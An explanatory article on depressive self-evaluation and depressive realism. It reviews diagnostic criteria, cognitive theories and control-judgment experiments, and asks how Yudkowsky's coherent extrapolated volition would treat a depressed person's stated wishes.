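# Depressive self-evaluation, depressive realism and the extrapolation of a depressed person's wishes

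## Depression, self-evaluation and the question of a person's idealized wishes

Depressive self-evaluation is how people judge their worth, abilities, control over events and future while depressed. These judgments tend to be harsh. According to the depressive distortion hypothesis, depression makes judgments less accurate and mostly makes them more negative. A rival hypothesis, depressive realism, is that depressed people judge some matters more accurately than nondepressed people. It grew out of a 1979 experiment in which students pressed a button and judged how much control they had over a light. The evidence for it has since proved weak and dependent on the task.

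The dispute matters for several ethical theories that say what is good for a person, or what others should do on her behalf, depends on what she would want under better conditions, for instance if she had all the facts. Anyone who applies such a theory to a depressed person has to decide which of her present beliefs and wishes to keep when working out what she would want, and which to discard as products of the illness.

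### Depressive episodes and questionnaire scores

A depressive episode is a period of at least two weeks of low mood or lost interest, with further symptoms, which a clinician diagnoses by interview. UpToDate's *DSM-5-TR diagnostic criteria for a major depressive episode* (2024) reprints the definition in the American Psychiatric Association's manual, which lists nine symptoms:

- depressed mood
- loss of interest or pleasure
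- a marked change in weight or appetite
- sleeping too little or too much
- agitation or slowing that other people can see
- fatigue
- feelings of worthlessness, or excessive or inappropriate guilt
- trouble concentrating or deciding
- recurrent thoughts of death or suicide

The person must have at least five of these symptoms in the same two weeks, including depressed mood or loss of interest, and they must be a change from how she was before. They must also cause serious distress or get in the way of ordinary life, and they must not result from a drug or another medical condition.

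Harsh self-judgment is partly built into the diagnosis of depression. A person can meet the criteria without feeling worthless, since five other symptoms are enough, but any group of patients will include many who qualified partly because they think badly of themselves. It is therefore unsurprising when a study finds that such a group thinks badly of itself. The word "inappropriate" matters too, because a clinician who ticks that item has decided that the guilt is out of proportion before any researcher has tested whether it is.

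The World Health Organization's manual, the ICD-11, has similar criteria. It requires five of ten symptoms, as the psychiatrist Mario Maj explains in *Mental, behavioral and neurodevelopmental disorders in the ICD-11*, and excludes episodes better explained by bereavement. Its wording, from which *The development and initial validation of self‐report measures of ICD‐11 depressive episode* derives a questionnaire, lists hopelessness as a separate symptom, while the American criteria mention it only as one form that depressed mood may take. According to WHO's *Depression*, about 280 million people had depression in 2019, including 5% of all adults.

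Interviews take time and trained staff, so researchers often use a questionnaire instead. The Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) has one item for each of the nine symptoms in the American diagnostic criteria. Respondents score each item from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), for a total between 0 and 27. The usual cutoff is 10. According to *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product*, which draws on a large meta-analysis, that cutoff identifies 88% of the people in whom a semi-structured interview finds a depressive episode and correctly rules out an episode in 86% of the rest.

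Those are respectable figures for a screening test, but they still produce many false alarms. Among a thousand people of whom 121 have an episode, the cutoff would correctly flag about 106, but it would also flag about 123 of the 879 who don't. More than half of those flagged would not have the condition. Real samples give similar results. Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2020), in *Patient Health Questionnaire-9 scores do not accurately estimate depression prevalence*, pooled 44 studies in which 9,242 people had completed both the questionnaire and an interview. On the questionnaire, 24.6% scored 10 or more, while the interviews found major depression in 12.1%. Screening cutoffs are deliberately inclusive, and no questionnaire of this kind covers everything an interview does, such as whether the symptoms impair the person's life or whether a physical illness could explain them. Raising the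 cutoff to 14 brought the two averages close together, but in individual studies the figures still differed by 4.8 percentage points on average.

Much of the research on depressive realism relied on an older questionnaire, the Beck Depression Inventory (BDI), usually given to students and often with a cutoff score of 10. Haaga and Solomon (1993), in *Impact of Kendall, Hollon, Beck, Hammen, and Ingram (1987)*, cite a study that interviewed 30 people who had scored 10 or more on two occasions, one to four weeks apart. Six had current major depression, eight had some other disorder, and sixteen had no current diagnosis. High scores are also associated with anxiety, so an effect of anxiety can be mistaken for an effect of depression.

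For this reason, the five researchers named in that title had recommended using "dysphoric" for people who report raised depressive symptoms on a questionnaire but have no clinical diagnosis. Haaga and Solomon examined 48 studies that cited this recommendation and had used the BDI without diagnosing anyone. Of these, 26 adopted the new term, but 24 of those 26 still based their rationale on theories of depression, and seven reverted to calling their participants depressed.

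Dysphoria may differ from clinical depression in more than severity. Haaga and Solomon cite research on attributional complexity, roughly a person's readiness to explain behavior by many interacting causes, in which mildly symptomatic people scored higher than controls without distress and diagnosed patients scored lower. They also describe the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's 1971 suggestion that people in mild low moods perceive events accurately while people with a clinical disorder do not. If Beck was right, a finding that dysphoric students judge well would not be evidence that patients do, and could even mislead. Yet *Depressive realism and clinical depression* (2010) observes that most demonstrations of depressive realism used nonclinical samples.

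### Bias, accuracy and metacognitive sensitivity

The question "Are depressed people realistic?" combines several questions, including whether their judgments are biased and whether they are accurate. Bias is the average direction and size of the error in a set of judgments. Accuracy is how close judgments come to the truth, whichever way they err. If 30% of job applications of a certain kind lead to an interview, a pessimist who predicts 20% has a bias of minus 10 percentage points, and an optimist who predicts 40% has a bias of plus 10. They are equally accurate because each is off by 10 points.

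A common way to score forecasts gives the same result. Count an interview as 1 and a rejection as 0, and take the square of the gap between forecast and outcome for each application. The pessimist averages 0.3 × 0.8² + 0.7 × 0.2² = 0.22, and the optimist 0.3 × 0.6² + 0.7 × 0.4² = 0.22. Somebody who predicted 30% every time would average 0.21. (Had the event been a bad one, such as a layoff, the person who said 40% would have been the gloomy one.)

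If the true rate falls to 20% and both people keep predicting as before, the pessimist is exactly right and the optimist is off by 20 points, although neither has learned anything. If the rate rises to 40%, their positions reverse. Someone who always guesses low will seem insightful whenever the right answer is low, so an experiment in which the right answer is always "none" or "very little" cannot distinguish good judgment from pessimism. The experimenter has to vary the right answer and check whether people's judgments change with it.

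Metacognitive sensitivity, which is distinct from bias, is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Suppose both applicants predict whether each of ten applications will succeed, say how sure they are of each prediction, and get seven right. The optimist is 75% sure every time. The pessimist is 70% sure of the seven right answers and 20% sure of the three wrong ones, an average of 55%. The pessimist is underconfident by 15 points and the optimist overconfident by 5, so the optimist is less biased. But only the pessimist's confidence helps show which answers to trust. A depressed person could similarly underrate all of her work and still know which parts were weaker.

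### Coherent extrapolated volition

One influential account of idealized wishes comes from the literature on artificial intelligence. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what a very powerful AI should aim at to help people, given that they often ask for things that would not help them. In his opening example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would choose box B if he knew the facts.

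The full proposal extends this to all of humanity and to much larger changes than a single fact. Our coherent extrapolated volition is what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together". The extrapolated wishes count only where they converge and support one another, and people must also endorse the procedure, so that their wishes are "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated, interpreted as we wish that interpreted". According to LessWrong, a discussion site where the idea is well known, people often use the term for what an idealized version of one person would want, without reference to AI. In this individual sense, extrapolated volition is what a person would want if they were improved in stated ways, such as knowing more or being more the person they wished to be.

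AI researchers still refer to the proposal, though often to distance themselves from it. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats it as a historical precursor and does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to any coherent endpoint. *Position* (2026) objects that it is "volitional all the way down", meaning that its only standard of correctness is still what people would want, and that no one can apply this standard without first solving the whole problem of extrapolation. The same paper grants that one ingredient, accurate belief, can already be checked against the outside world. For a depressed person, that ingredient is also the least controversial, since few people would object to giving her true information.

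The clause about the people we wished we were is harder. Yudkowsky illustrates it with Fred again, who now wants to kill a man named Steve. Fred says he wants this because Steve hurts people, but that is a rationalization, and his real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes one day to hate nobody. If the procedure models Fred with less hatred, he is horrified at what he had wanted. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. The procedure is justified in removing the hatred because Fred himself wishes to be rid of it.

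The argument often holds just as well for depression as for hatred. Many depressed people wish above all to be well. For them, the clause describes the well self, the person they are, were or would be outside a depressive episode, so a model that removed the illness would match their wishes.

A depressed person's ideal self is the person she wishes to be, but that wish may itself come from the illness, so her ideal self may not resemble her well self. Someone who feels worthless may wish to be a person who needs nothing from anyone, or who punishes herself properly for her failings. Accepting such a wish at face value would move her further from health. Discounting it as a symptom requires a standard of health, and if that standard does not come from her, the procedure no longer extrapolates only her volition. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) argues more generally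 that conditions such as full information and calm reflection, which are supposed to pick out a person's idealized preferences, are themselves preferences about preferences.

Yudkowsky holds that it is circular to ask which definition of wisdom a person would choose if she were wiser, but that one can ask which she would choose if she knew more and thought faster, then ask the resulting person again, and so on. He writes that the extrapolation must climb "from the foothills of your current self". If the current self is in a depressive episode, the extrapolation starts there, and one that began a year earlier might have reached a different result. He raises infants, people with brain damage and people with Alzheimer's disease as hard cases for extrapolating individuals one at a time, because their own volitions might not include a wish to be rescued. He does not discuss depression, where the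 person can usually speak, argue and object.

Under Yudkowsky's scheme, a depressed person's objections carry weight, at least between human beings. He warns that a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's volition past the point where the friend would readily agree, because our guesses are unreliable and our urge to interfere with others for their own good is strong. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. Yudkowsky allows exceptions, such as parents and children, and thinks that different precautions apply to a machine with far greater powers. He leaves open whether a depressive episode is an exception.

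### Mara's three statements

Mara is an invented person in a depressive episode. She says three things about herself, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

Somebody could check Mara's claim "I am bad at my job" now, against her error rate, her deadlines or the opinion of colleagues who do not know how she feels. The answer may depend on the standard of comparison she has in mind. The claim may be true. According to WHO, depression can impair productivity at work, and problems at work can be a cause of depression. If Mara's work was good before the episode began, she could be right that it is poor this month but wrong to conclude that she is bad at her job.

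When a depressed person says "Nothing will improve," she is making a forecast, and it is fairer to read it as giving improvement a very low probability than as ruling it out. A single improvement would refute the literal claim, but one outcome cannot show whether the low probability was reasonable. To judge that, researchers need to compare many forecasts from many people with what later happened to them. Such a forecast can also help make itself true if a person who expects nothing from treatment does not seek it.

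A depressed woman who says "I want to stop being a burden, and would rather not exist" is expressing both a belief and a value judgment. She believes she is a burden, and her family could tell her whether they see it that way. But no fact about her family settles how much being a burden should count against a life. One test is to ask how much of the wish would remain if she came to believe that her family wanted her there. If none of it did, knowing more would have been enough, and there would be no need for the harder clause of Yudkowsky's formula, which asks what she would want if she were more the person she wished she were. If some of it did, it could be a considered view of her life or the low mood itself. These can't be distinguished using the diagnostic criteria for depression, because recurrent thoughts of death count as a symptom whatever reasons the person gives.

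Evidence about one of the statements does not carry over to the others. A glowing appraisal from Mara's manager would correct her view of her work but might not change her wish not to exist. An accurate forecast would not give that wish authority either, since a person can see her situation clearly and still, because of her mood, give the wrong weight to what she sees. Even if she were mistaken about every fact, anyone acting on wishes other than the ones she expresses would still have to show that they were entitled to do so. The two questions to pursue are therefore whether judgments like Mara's are wrong, and whether a model of what she would want may take the place of what she says she wants.

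## Theories of how depression shapes what people think of themselves

When Mara concludes that she is bad at her job, her depression may have distorted how she reads the evidence. It may instead have removed a flattering bias she used to share with her colleagues, or raised the standard by which she judges her work. Psychologists have developed theories around each possibility, and the theories differ on when to expect a depressed person's judgments to be wrong.

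### Beck's cognitive model

Aaron Beck trained in a psychoanalytic tradition that explained depression as anger turned inward. Beck, Rush and colleagues (2024) recount in *Cognitive Therapy of Depression* that he looked for this hidden hostility in his patients' dreams and found less of it in depressed patients than in others. The depressed patients' dreams instead had themes of loss and defeat, which the same patients also voiced when awake. He concluded that they believed what they told him and that these beliefs were the core of the problem.

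In Beck's model, a person prone to depression holds core beliefs about herself, most of which come down to being incompetent or being unlovable. They form part of a schema, a lasting pattern of memories and expectations through which she interprets events. A schema can lie dormant for years until a stressful event activates it. The event is typically a loss, which Kovacs and Beck (1985), in *Maladaptive Cognitive Structures in Depression*, define broadly enough to include a setback to a cherished goal. The active schema then produces automatic thoughts, which are quick, unbidden verdicts on whatever is happening. They lower her mood, and a low mood makes the next negative interpretation more likely. As the episode deepens, more and more events set the schema off, until she can no longer consider that she might be mistaken. (Beck and colleagues now allow that people who become depressed only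 after a major misfortune may have had no such schema beforehand.)

Beck grouped the resulting thoughts into a negative triad: the self is defective, the world is hostile or too demanding, and the future holds nothing good. He also named the errors of reasoning that keep these views in place. The 2024 book lists ten:

- **Selective abstraction:** judging a whole experience by one detail. A man whose boss refuses him a raise decides that the boss thinks him worthless, though nobody else got a raise and his review was good.
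- **Arbitrary inference:** drawing a conclusion without evidence, or against it. Someone trips on a train and is sure that all the passengers think he is an idiot.
- **Overgeneralization:** making a rule out of one or two incidents. After a disappointment, a person decides that nothing ever goes her way.
- **Labeling:** turning an event into a trait. Someone who misses out on a job calls himself a loser.
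- **Magnification and minimization:** a bad quiz grade means certain failure, while a good one means nothing because the final exam is still to come.
- **Personalization:** a guest assumes that the others had no fun because he was there.
- **All-or-none thinking:** a person sees herself as completely unlovable, with nothing between that and perfection.
- **Disqualifying the positive:** if I could do it, it must have been easy.
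- **Emotional reasoning:** I feel embarrassed, so I must be an idiot.
- **Moral imperatives, or "shoulds":** I should have been kinder, and I am guilty because I wasn't.

Other writers divide up the errors differently. According to *The Relationship between Depression Severity and Cognitive Errors*, Yurica and DiTomasso counted 17 in the literature in 2005.

These labels mostly describe how a person reached a conclusion, and a badly reasoned conclusion can still be true. After her boyfriend failed to call, one of Kovacs and Beck's patients decided that he probably didn't want to see her anymore. She had no evidence for this, but she may well have been right. If a therapist finds several of the ten errors in Mara's thinking, he has shown that she needs better reasons for calling herself bad at her job, but he would still have to look at her work to find out whether she is.

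Beck and colleagues do, however, hold that a patient's views of himself, the world and the future are distorted while he is depressed, and that he probably would have seen this before the episode and will see it again afterwards. If they are right, that is a strong reason to consult the well self. But they add that there is often some truth in the negative thought, and that most patients without psychosis can judge what is true if they think carefully, which they tend not to do when their emotions are strong. The model therefore predicts errors mainly in upsetting, personal judgments, so it is not refuted when a depressed person does well on a dull laboratory task. It also does not require people who are not depressed to be accurate. Kovacs and Beck explicitly reject the idea that a well-adjusted person is one who thinks logically.

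Stone and Glass (1986), in *Cognitive Distortion of Social Feedback in Depression*, tested the model in a social setting. They had 51 students, 25 of them dysphoric, chat with a partner while a psychologist supposedly watched. Each student then read 30 comments on his or her social skills, of which either 21 or 9 were positive. Dysphoric students rated the positive and negative comments much as the others did when they first read them. The difference appeared in memory:

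| Positive comments given | Recalled by dysphoric students | Recalled by nondepressed students |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 18.9 | 24.5 |
| 9 | 15.7 | 11.2 |

The two conditions differed by 12 positive comments. The nondepressed students' answers differed by about 13 and the dysphoric students' by about 3, so the dysphoric students' memories reflected the real difference poorly. (The exact right answers are uncertain, because students could also count some of the six neutral comments as positive.) This supports Beck's view that depression distorts the memory of praise. But a simple negative filter would not explain the second row, where the dysphoric students recalled slightly more praise than the others. That difference may be due to chance.

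Much of the other evidence for negative schemas comes from self-referent word tasks. A participant sees adjectives such as "successful" or "awful" and presses a key to say whether each describes her. After a few minutes of unrelated work, she takes a surprise test of how many words she can recall. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Transdiagnostic clustering of self-schema from self-referential judgements identifies subtypes of healthy personality*, review consistent findings from this task. Depressed people accept more negative words and fewer positive ones, and in several studies they also remember more of the negative words they accepted. The words they accept indicate the severity of their symptoms better than the words they remember.

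Tan and colleagues then asked whether negative self-schemas are all alike. They grouped 119 patients with past or current depressive or anxiety symptoms by the words they accepted as describing themselves, and did the same with 115 healthy adults. They found five groups in each sample. The patient groups included a "self-critical" group and an "anxious to please" group, which suggests that two equally depressed people may think badly of themselves in different ways. These findings don't show whether people's self-judgments are accurate, because the researchers have no independent record of who is awful or successful. Some association between negative self-schemas and depression is also almost guaranteed, since harsh self-judgment is itself a symptom of depression.

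### Learned helplessness and hopelessness

Learned helplessness theory began with experiments in which dogs that had received shocks they could not escape later failed to escape shocks they could have ended by jumping over a barrier. *Learned Helplessness in Humans* (Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale, 1978) describes a similar experiment by Hiroto with students. One group heard loud noise that they could stop by pressing a button four times, another heard noise that they could not stop, and a third heard none. All three groups then heard a new noise that they could stop by moving a lever. Students in the first and third groups soon learned to do this, while the typical student in the second group sat and listened.

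According to the theory, these students had learned that their actions made no difference. Psychologists measure how much difference an action makes by its contingency, or ΔP, which is the chance of an outcome after acting minus its chance after not acting. If a noise stops 40% of the time whether or not someone presses a button, ΔP is zero and she has no control. Someone who comes to expect a ΔP of zero tries less often, feels low and finds it hard to learn that she has control when she does. The theory predicts that helpless people will judge their control correctly when they have none and underestimate it when they have some. The 1979 button-and-light experiment tested this prediction.

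The original theory could not explain why depressed people blame themselves for things they believe they cannot control. Abramson and colleagues answered by distinguishing two kinds of helplessness. In both, people expect their efforts to be useless, but they lose self-esteem only when they believe that others could succeed. A father whose child has incurable leukemia believes that nobody could save the child, so he has no reason to think less of himself. A student who fails despite endless study and private tutors believes that his classmates could pass, so he concludes that he is stupid.

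The revised theory classifies explanations of bad events along three dimensions. *Causal Explanations as a Risk Factor for Depression* (Peterson and Seligman, 1984) illustrates them with an overdrawn bank account. An internal explanation (I forgot to enter a check) threatens self-esteem more than an external one (the bank made a mistake). A stable cause, such as always having trouble with figures, makes helplessness last longer than a passing cause, such as the flu. A global cause spreads helplessness to other parts of life. "I'm incapable of doing anything right" is internal, stable and global, and a person who habitually explains bad events this way is at greater risk of depression when such events occur.

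In an early experiment, Klein, Fencil-Morse and Seligman (*Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure*, 1976) found that depressed people did much better on anagrams when they blamed an earlier failure on the difficulty of the problems rather than on their own incompetence.

Under the revised theory, a pessimistic explanation can be true. The student may lack the ability, and Peterson and Seligman count reality among the influences on what people believe, since the death of a spouse is a permanent loss that affects most of life. In their standard questionnaire, people imagine events such as a date that goes badly, name the main cause and rate it on the three dimensions. An imagined date has no actual cause, so researchers can use the answers to identify a pessimistic habit but not to show that anyone is mistaken.

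Mayer, Schröder and colleagues (2026), in *Causal attributions shape the formation of novel ability self-beliefs*, studied how people's explanations for feedback affect the opinions they form of their own ability. They had 64 students estimate things like the height of houses, and after each estimate gave them an invented score that supposedly showed how they compared with other students. In half of the trials, the students knew that a computer might have altered the score, and said whether they thought it had. When they thought it had, they changed their expectations about half as much as when they took the score to be their own.

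The students also adjusted their expectations more after bad news than after good. Mayer and colleagues modeled each change in expectation as a fraction of the gap between the score and what the student had expected. The median fraction was 0.24 for disappointing scores and 0.11 for pleasing ones. If we ignore a correction for extreme scores, a student who expected to beat 50% of the others would drop to about 45% after a score of 30%, but would rise only to about 52% after a score of 70%. The imbalance tended to be larger in students with more depressive symptoms, although the correlation was weak (−0.26, with a confidence interval that nearly reached zero).

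On the 1978 theory, those students should also have been more inclined to blame themselves for bad scores and less inclined to take credit for good ones. Mayer and colleagues found no reliable sign of this. Most students tended to hold the computer responsible for bad scores more than for good ones. This self-serving habit was weaker in students with low self-esteem, but not clearly weaker in those with more depressive symptoms. The study had only 64 students, none selected for a diagnosis, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

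How a person explains a bad event can also differ from what she expects to follow from it. In an example from Peterson and Seligman, a freak accident leaves someone blind. The cause will not recur, but the blindness will last and will affect nearly everything. In 1989 Lyn Abramson, Gerald Metalsky and Lauren Alloy revised the theory again, adding as separate factors the consequences a person expects from a bad event and what she thinks it reveals about her. These inferences can lead to hopelessness, the expectation that bad things will happen, or that good things won't, and that one can do nothing about it. In the new theory, hopelessness is enough to cause a particular kind of depression.

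*The hopelessness theory of depression* (1988), a preliminary statement of the theory, presents this "hopelessness depression" as a previously unidentified subtype defined partly by its cause. The theory therefore allows for depressed people who are not hopeless, but a hopeless person who never developed the symptoms would be evidence against it. A systematic review, *The Hopelessness Theory of Depression* (2015), found consistent support for several of the theory's main components. That support concerns what leads to depression, and hopelessness could bring on an episode in someone whose prospects really are bad. The theory therefore leaves open whether Mara's "Nothing will improve" is a poor forecast.

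### Positive illusions

In 1988 the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued that most mentally healthy people think too well of themselves, exaggerate their control over events and expect too much of the future. They claimed that these positive illusions make people happier, keep them working at hard tasks and help them cope with misfortunes such as serious illness. They also claimed that people who are mildly depressed or low in self-esteem have more balanced views. Depressive realism fits this account, since depression would remove a bias that other people still have.

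But losing a positive bias does not necessarily make a person accurate, because nothing in the theory implies that their opinion of themselves will stop falling once it is accurate. If Mara used to overrate her work by 10 points and her opinion of it drops by 25, she now underrates it by 15.

The psychologists Randall Colvin and Jack Block objected in 1994 that much of the evidence included no independent measure of the truth. Suppose that 80 out of 100 students place themselves in the top half of their class. At least 30 of them must be wrong, but the survey doesn't show which ones, or whether they are happier than the rest. Such a survey still shows that overrating oneself is common. Taylor and Brown defended their theory in a reply the same year, and Taylor and her colleagues have argued that the illusions are mild and that people become more realistic when it matters, for instance while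 deciding whether to take a job. The claimed link with mental health is easier to dispute. In 1992 William Compton had described a group of people with high self-esteem, no apparent illusions and no depression, so illusions cannot be necessary for feeling good about oneself. Healthy people also make unflattering errors, since most people rate themselves below average at difficult things such as riding a unicycle.

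If Taylor and Brown are even partly right, two of the improvements in Yudkowsky's formula conflict, because Mara would overrate her control and her prospects if she were well, and more knowledge would correct those errors. If her mood when well depends partly on these illusions, combining that mood with accurate beliefs may describe a person Mara has never been and could not easily become.

### The actual self and the ideal self

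E. Tory Higgins's self-discrepancy theory, published in 1987, compares the attributes a person believes she has (her actual self) with two standards she holds herself to. These are her ideal self and her "ought" self, the person she feels a duty to be. Falling short of the ideal leads to sadness and disappointment, and falling short of duty leads to fear and agitation. Higgins measured the gaps by asking people to list attributes for each self and then counting how many clashed and how many matched.

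The count measures the gap between how people see themselves and how they wish to be, but it doesn't show which of the two has changed. Suppose that when Mara is well, she rates her competence at 5 out of 10 and wishes it were 7. During a depressive episode, the gap grows from 2 points to 5. She may now rate herself 2 while still hoping for 7, or still rate herself 5 but feel that only a 10 would be acceptable.

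If Mara has lowered her opinion of herself, her ideal is unchanged. A procedure that asks what she would want if she were more the person she wished to be would aim at the same person as before the episode. Any mistake is in her belief about what she is like now, and accurate information about her work might correct it. If her ideal has risen instead, information will not help, because she is not wrong about herself. A procedure that accepted the inflated ideal would model a Mara who might well endorse the harshness that the real Mara suffers from.

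Clinicians see inflated standards in depressed patients. One of Kovacs and Beck's patients felt that she must study every day, keep in regular touch with her family, ask little of others and always look neat. They traced these rules to the premise that she had to be perfect at everything. Another patient, a historian, believed that her life was worthless unless she made every hour count and pleased everyone around her.

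These cases do not show that the episode raised the standard. Kovacs and Beck suspected that such rules date from childhood and persist between episodes, when the person seldom feels their effect. If so, Mara would have the same perfectionist ideal when well, and replacing her present wishes with those of her well self would not remove it. Studies that compare people's goals during and after an episode can help show which account is right.

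### How negative beliefs survive good news

Depressed people encounter plenty of evidence against their harsh beliefs, so a complete theory must also explain why they keep these beliefs. The psychologist Tobias Kube and his coworkers point to cognitive immunization, in which a person discounts good news and so keeps her belief. If Mara's manager praises a report she wrote, Mara may decide that the manager was being kind or that this report was unusually easy.

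*How mood shapes belief updating bias in depression* (Bottemanne, Frileux and colleagues, 2025) places such behavior within a general theory that the brain constantly predicts what will happen and corrects its predictions when they fail. The size of each correction depends on precision-weighting, which gives more weight to the more reliable of two sources. Say Mara puts the quality of her work at 20 out of 100 and the praise implies 80. She would settle on 50 if she trusted both equally, but would move only to 32 if she gave her old belief four times as much weight. A depressed person may hold her negative beliefs too firmly, give good news too little weight, or both.

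A firmly held belief can be rational. Someone with ten years of poor reviews should not change her opinion of her work much after a single compliment. When interpreting evidence that depressed people are slow to revise their beliefs, researchers therefore have to consider what those people already had reason to believe.

This problem arises in *Differences between persistent and episodic depression in processing novel positive information* (Kube, Rapo and colleagues, 2025), a study of 54 patients with persistent depression, lasting at least two years, and 102 with episodic depression. All of them watched videos in which actors played patients whom psychotherapy had helped. On a scale from 0 to 10, expectations of treatment rose by 0.46 points in the episodic group and 0.22 in the persistent group. The difference between the groups was largest among patients told to look for ways they differed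 from the people in the videos, an instruction meant to encourage immunization.

Yet the two groups scored about the same on a questionnaire designed to measure immunization directly. Either the questionnaire failed to detect immunization or something else slowed the persistent group down. Kube and colleagues suggest past disappointments with treatment as a cause, although they had not recorded the patients' treatment histories. They concede that greater skepticism may be realistic for people whose past treatment failed.

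Immunization may also work by limiting how widely people apply good news about themselves. The Association for Psychological Science's *Depression May Cause Us to View Success as an Exception* describes an earlier study in which Kube's group gave 379 people invented praise for their results on a test of emotional intelligence. People with and without depressive symptoms raised their expectations for that test to a similar degree. Only those without symptoms seemed to expect more of themselves on related tasks, but this difference was not statistically significant. Bottemanne and colleagues report that research on belief updating is divided on whether depressed people respond too little to good news or too much to bad news. Either tendency would leave them too pessimistic once their circumstances had improved.

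### Rival predictions

The theories differ in which errors they predict depressed people will make. Their originators did not address every kind of judgment, so some entries in the table are inferences from the theory's proposed mechanism.

| Theory | Judgments of control | Self-ratings | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beck's model | Too low in upsetting, personal matters; possibly accurate in neutral ones | Too low | Too gloomy |
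| Learned helplessness | Accurate when there is no control, too low when there is some | Lower when the person blames a failure on herself, rightly or wrongly | Too gloomy where effort would help |
| Hopelessness theory | Low, rightly or wrongly | Often low, rightly or wrongly | Gloomy, rightly or wrongly |
| Positive illusions | Closer to the truth than those of healthy people, who overrate their control | Closer to the truth than those of healthy people, who overrate themselves | Closer to the truth than those of healthy people, who are too hopeful |
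| Self-discrepancy theory | No prediction | Too low if the person has marked herself down; unchanged if only her ideal has risen | No prediction |
| Cognitive immunization | Too low after control has increased | Too low after successes | Too gloomy after circumstances have improved |

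## Experiments on judging one's own control

The predictions about control are the easiest to test, because an experimenter can set how much control a person has and then ask her how much she thinks she had. An experimenter cannot set a person's worth or prospects in the same way, which helps explain why so much of the debate about depressive realism has concerned experiments in which people press buttons.

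### The button-and-light task

A participant faces a button and a light. On each of about 40 trials she either presses the button or leaves it alone, and the light then comes on or stays off. At the end she rates how much control she had, usually from 0 (none) to 100 (total). The experimenter has fixed the contingency (ΔP) in advance by setting the chance of a light after a press and after no press. Here is one possible session:

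| | Light on | Light off | Chance of a light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed (20 trials) | 15 | 5 | 75% |
| Did not press (20 trials) | 15 | 5 | 75% |

ΔP is 15/20 − 15/20 = 0, so the button has no effect on the light. Yet the light comes on in 30 of the 40 trials, 15 of them just after the participant presses, so she could easily believe she caused it. If the light had stayed off in all 20 trials without a press, ΔP would have been 0.75 and she would have been largely right.

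ΔP would also be zero if the light came on in only 5 of the 20 trials in each row. But according to *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning*, people tend to rate their control higher when the light comes on often, even though they have no control in either case. Psychologists call this the outcome-density effect, and the inflated ratings are a standard example of an illusion of control.

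To judge her control correctly, a participant has to compare what happens when she acts with what happens when she does nothing. Someone who just wants the light to come on has little reason to make that comparison.

### The four experiments of 1979

Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson ran four versions of this task with 288 students, half of whom had raised scores on the Beck Depression Inventory. Alloy and Abramson called these students depressed, but a raised score alone is only enough to call someone dysphoric.

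| Experiment | Real control | What varied | Nondepressed students | Dysphoric students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some | How much control the button gave | Accurate | Accurate |
| 2 | None | Light on in 25% or 75% of trials | Low ratings at 25%, too high at 75% | Close to zero in both |
| 3 | None | Whether students stood to win or lose money | Too high when they could win | Accurate |
| 4 | Some | Whether students stood to win or lose money | Too low when they could lose | Accurate |

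The two groups therefore differed in only one condition of each of the last three experiments. When the button worked and no money was at stake, they judged their control equally well. They also gave similar ratings when the button was useless and the light rarely came on. The nondepressed students erred in ways that flattered them, overrating their control when the light came on often or earned them money and underrating it when the results were unwelcome.

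The results went against learned helplessness theory, because the dysphoric students did not underestimate their control when they had some. Their accuracy in experiments 1 and 4 is also the study's best evidence for depressive realism, since a habit of answering "not much" would have produced wrong answers there.

Alloy and Abramson's paper, whose title includes the phrase "sadder but wiser?", became famous, and other researchers had cited it more than 2,000 times by 2022. But many of the follow-up experiments concentrated on the second experiment's most striking condition, in which the button had no effect and the light came on often. That condition makes it hardest to distinguish good judgment from a general reluctance to claim control.

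### When the difference appears and disappears

In 1985 Benassi and Mahler had some students do the task alone and others in front of an observer. *moderately more than you wanted to know depressive realism*, a LessWrong post that goes through the early replications, describes their results as a weak replication of a rather specific effect. The usual pattern disappeared when somebody was watching. In one comparison dysphoric and nondepressed students gave similar ratings, and the post interprets another as showing that the dysphoric students were now the overconfident ones. An observer should not make much difference if dysphoric people are simply better at perceiving control, but could well affect how much control people are willing to claim.

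Allan, Siegel and Hannah developed a related idea in 2007 using signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyze tasks such as spotting a faint blip on a radar screen. The theory distinguishes a person's sensitivity, how well she can tell a real signal from noise, from her criterion, how much evidence she wants before she reports a signal. Suppose Ana and Ben each try 20 buttons, of which 10 work and 10 are dead. Ana says "it works" about 9 of the working buttons and 5 of the dead ones. Ben says it about 5 of the working buttons and 1 of the dead ones. Both are right 14 times out of 20, and the theory's usual measure of sensitivity is the same for both, but Ben wants more evidence before he says a button works. A researcher who tested them only on dead buttons would find Ben right nine times out of ten and Ana right half the time, and might conclude that Ben was the better judge.

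On this reading, depression changes the criterion but not sensitivity. Depressed people should then judge their control more accurately than others when they have none, and less accurately when they have some. The 1979 results fit the first prediction but not the second, because the dysphoric students did not underrate their control when the button worked.

#### Pauses between trials

In most versions of the task, a pause follows each trial, during which the participant cannot press and the light stays off. In 2005 Rachel Msetfi and her coworkers varied the length of this pause, which earlier researchers had treated as unimportant, along with the frequency of the light. According to *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning*, the original effect appeared only when the pauses were long and the light was frequent. With short pauses or a rarer light, nondepressed participants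 did not overestimate their control.

Pauses could affect ratings of control because a participant may count each one as another time she did not press and saw no light. If she adds 40 pauses to the session in the table above, counting each once, the light comes on in 15 of 60 cases without a press, or 25%, and ΔP becomes 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. A control rating of 50 would then be correct by her count. The dysphoric participants' ratings did not change with the length of the pause, so they seem not to have counted the pauses.

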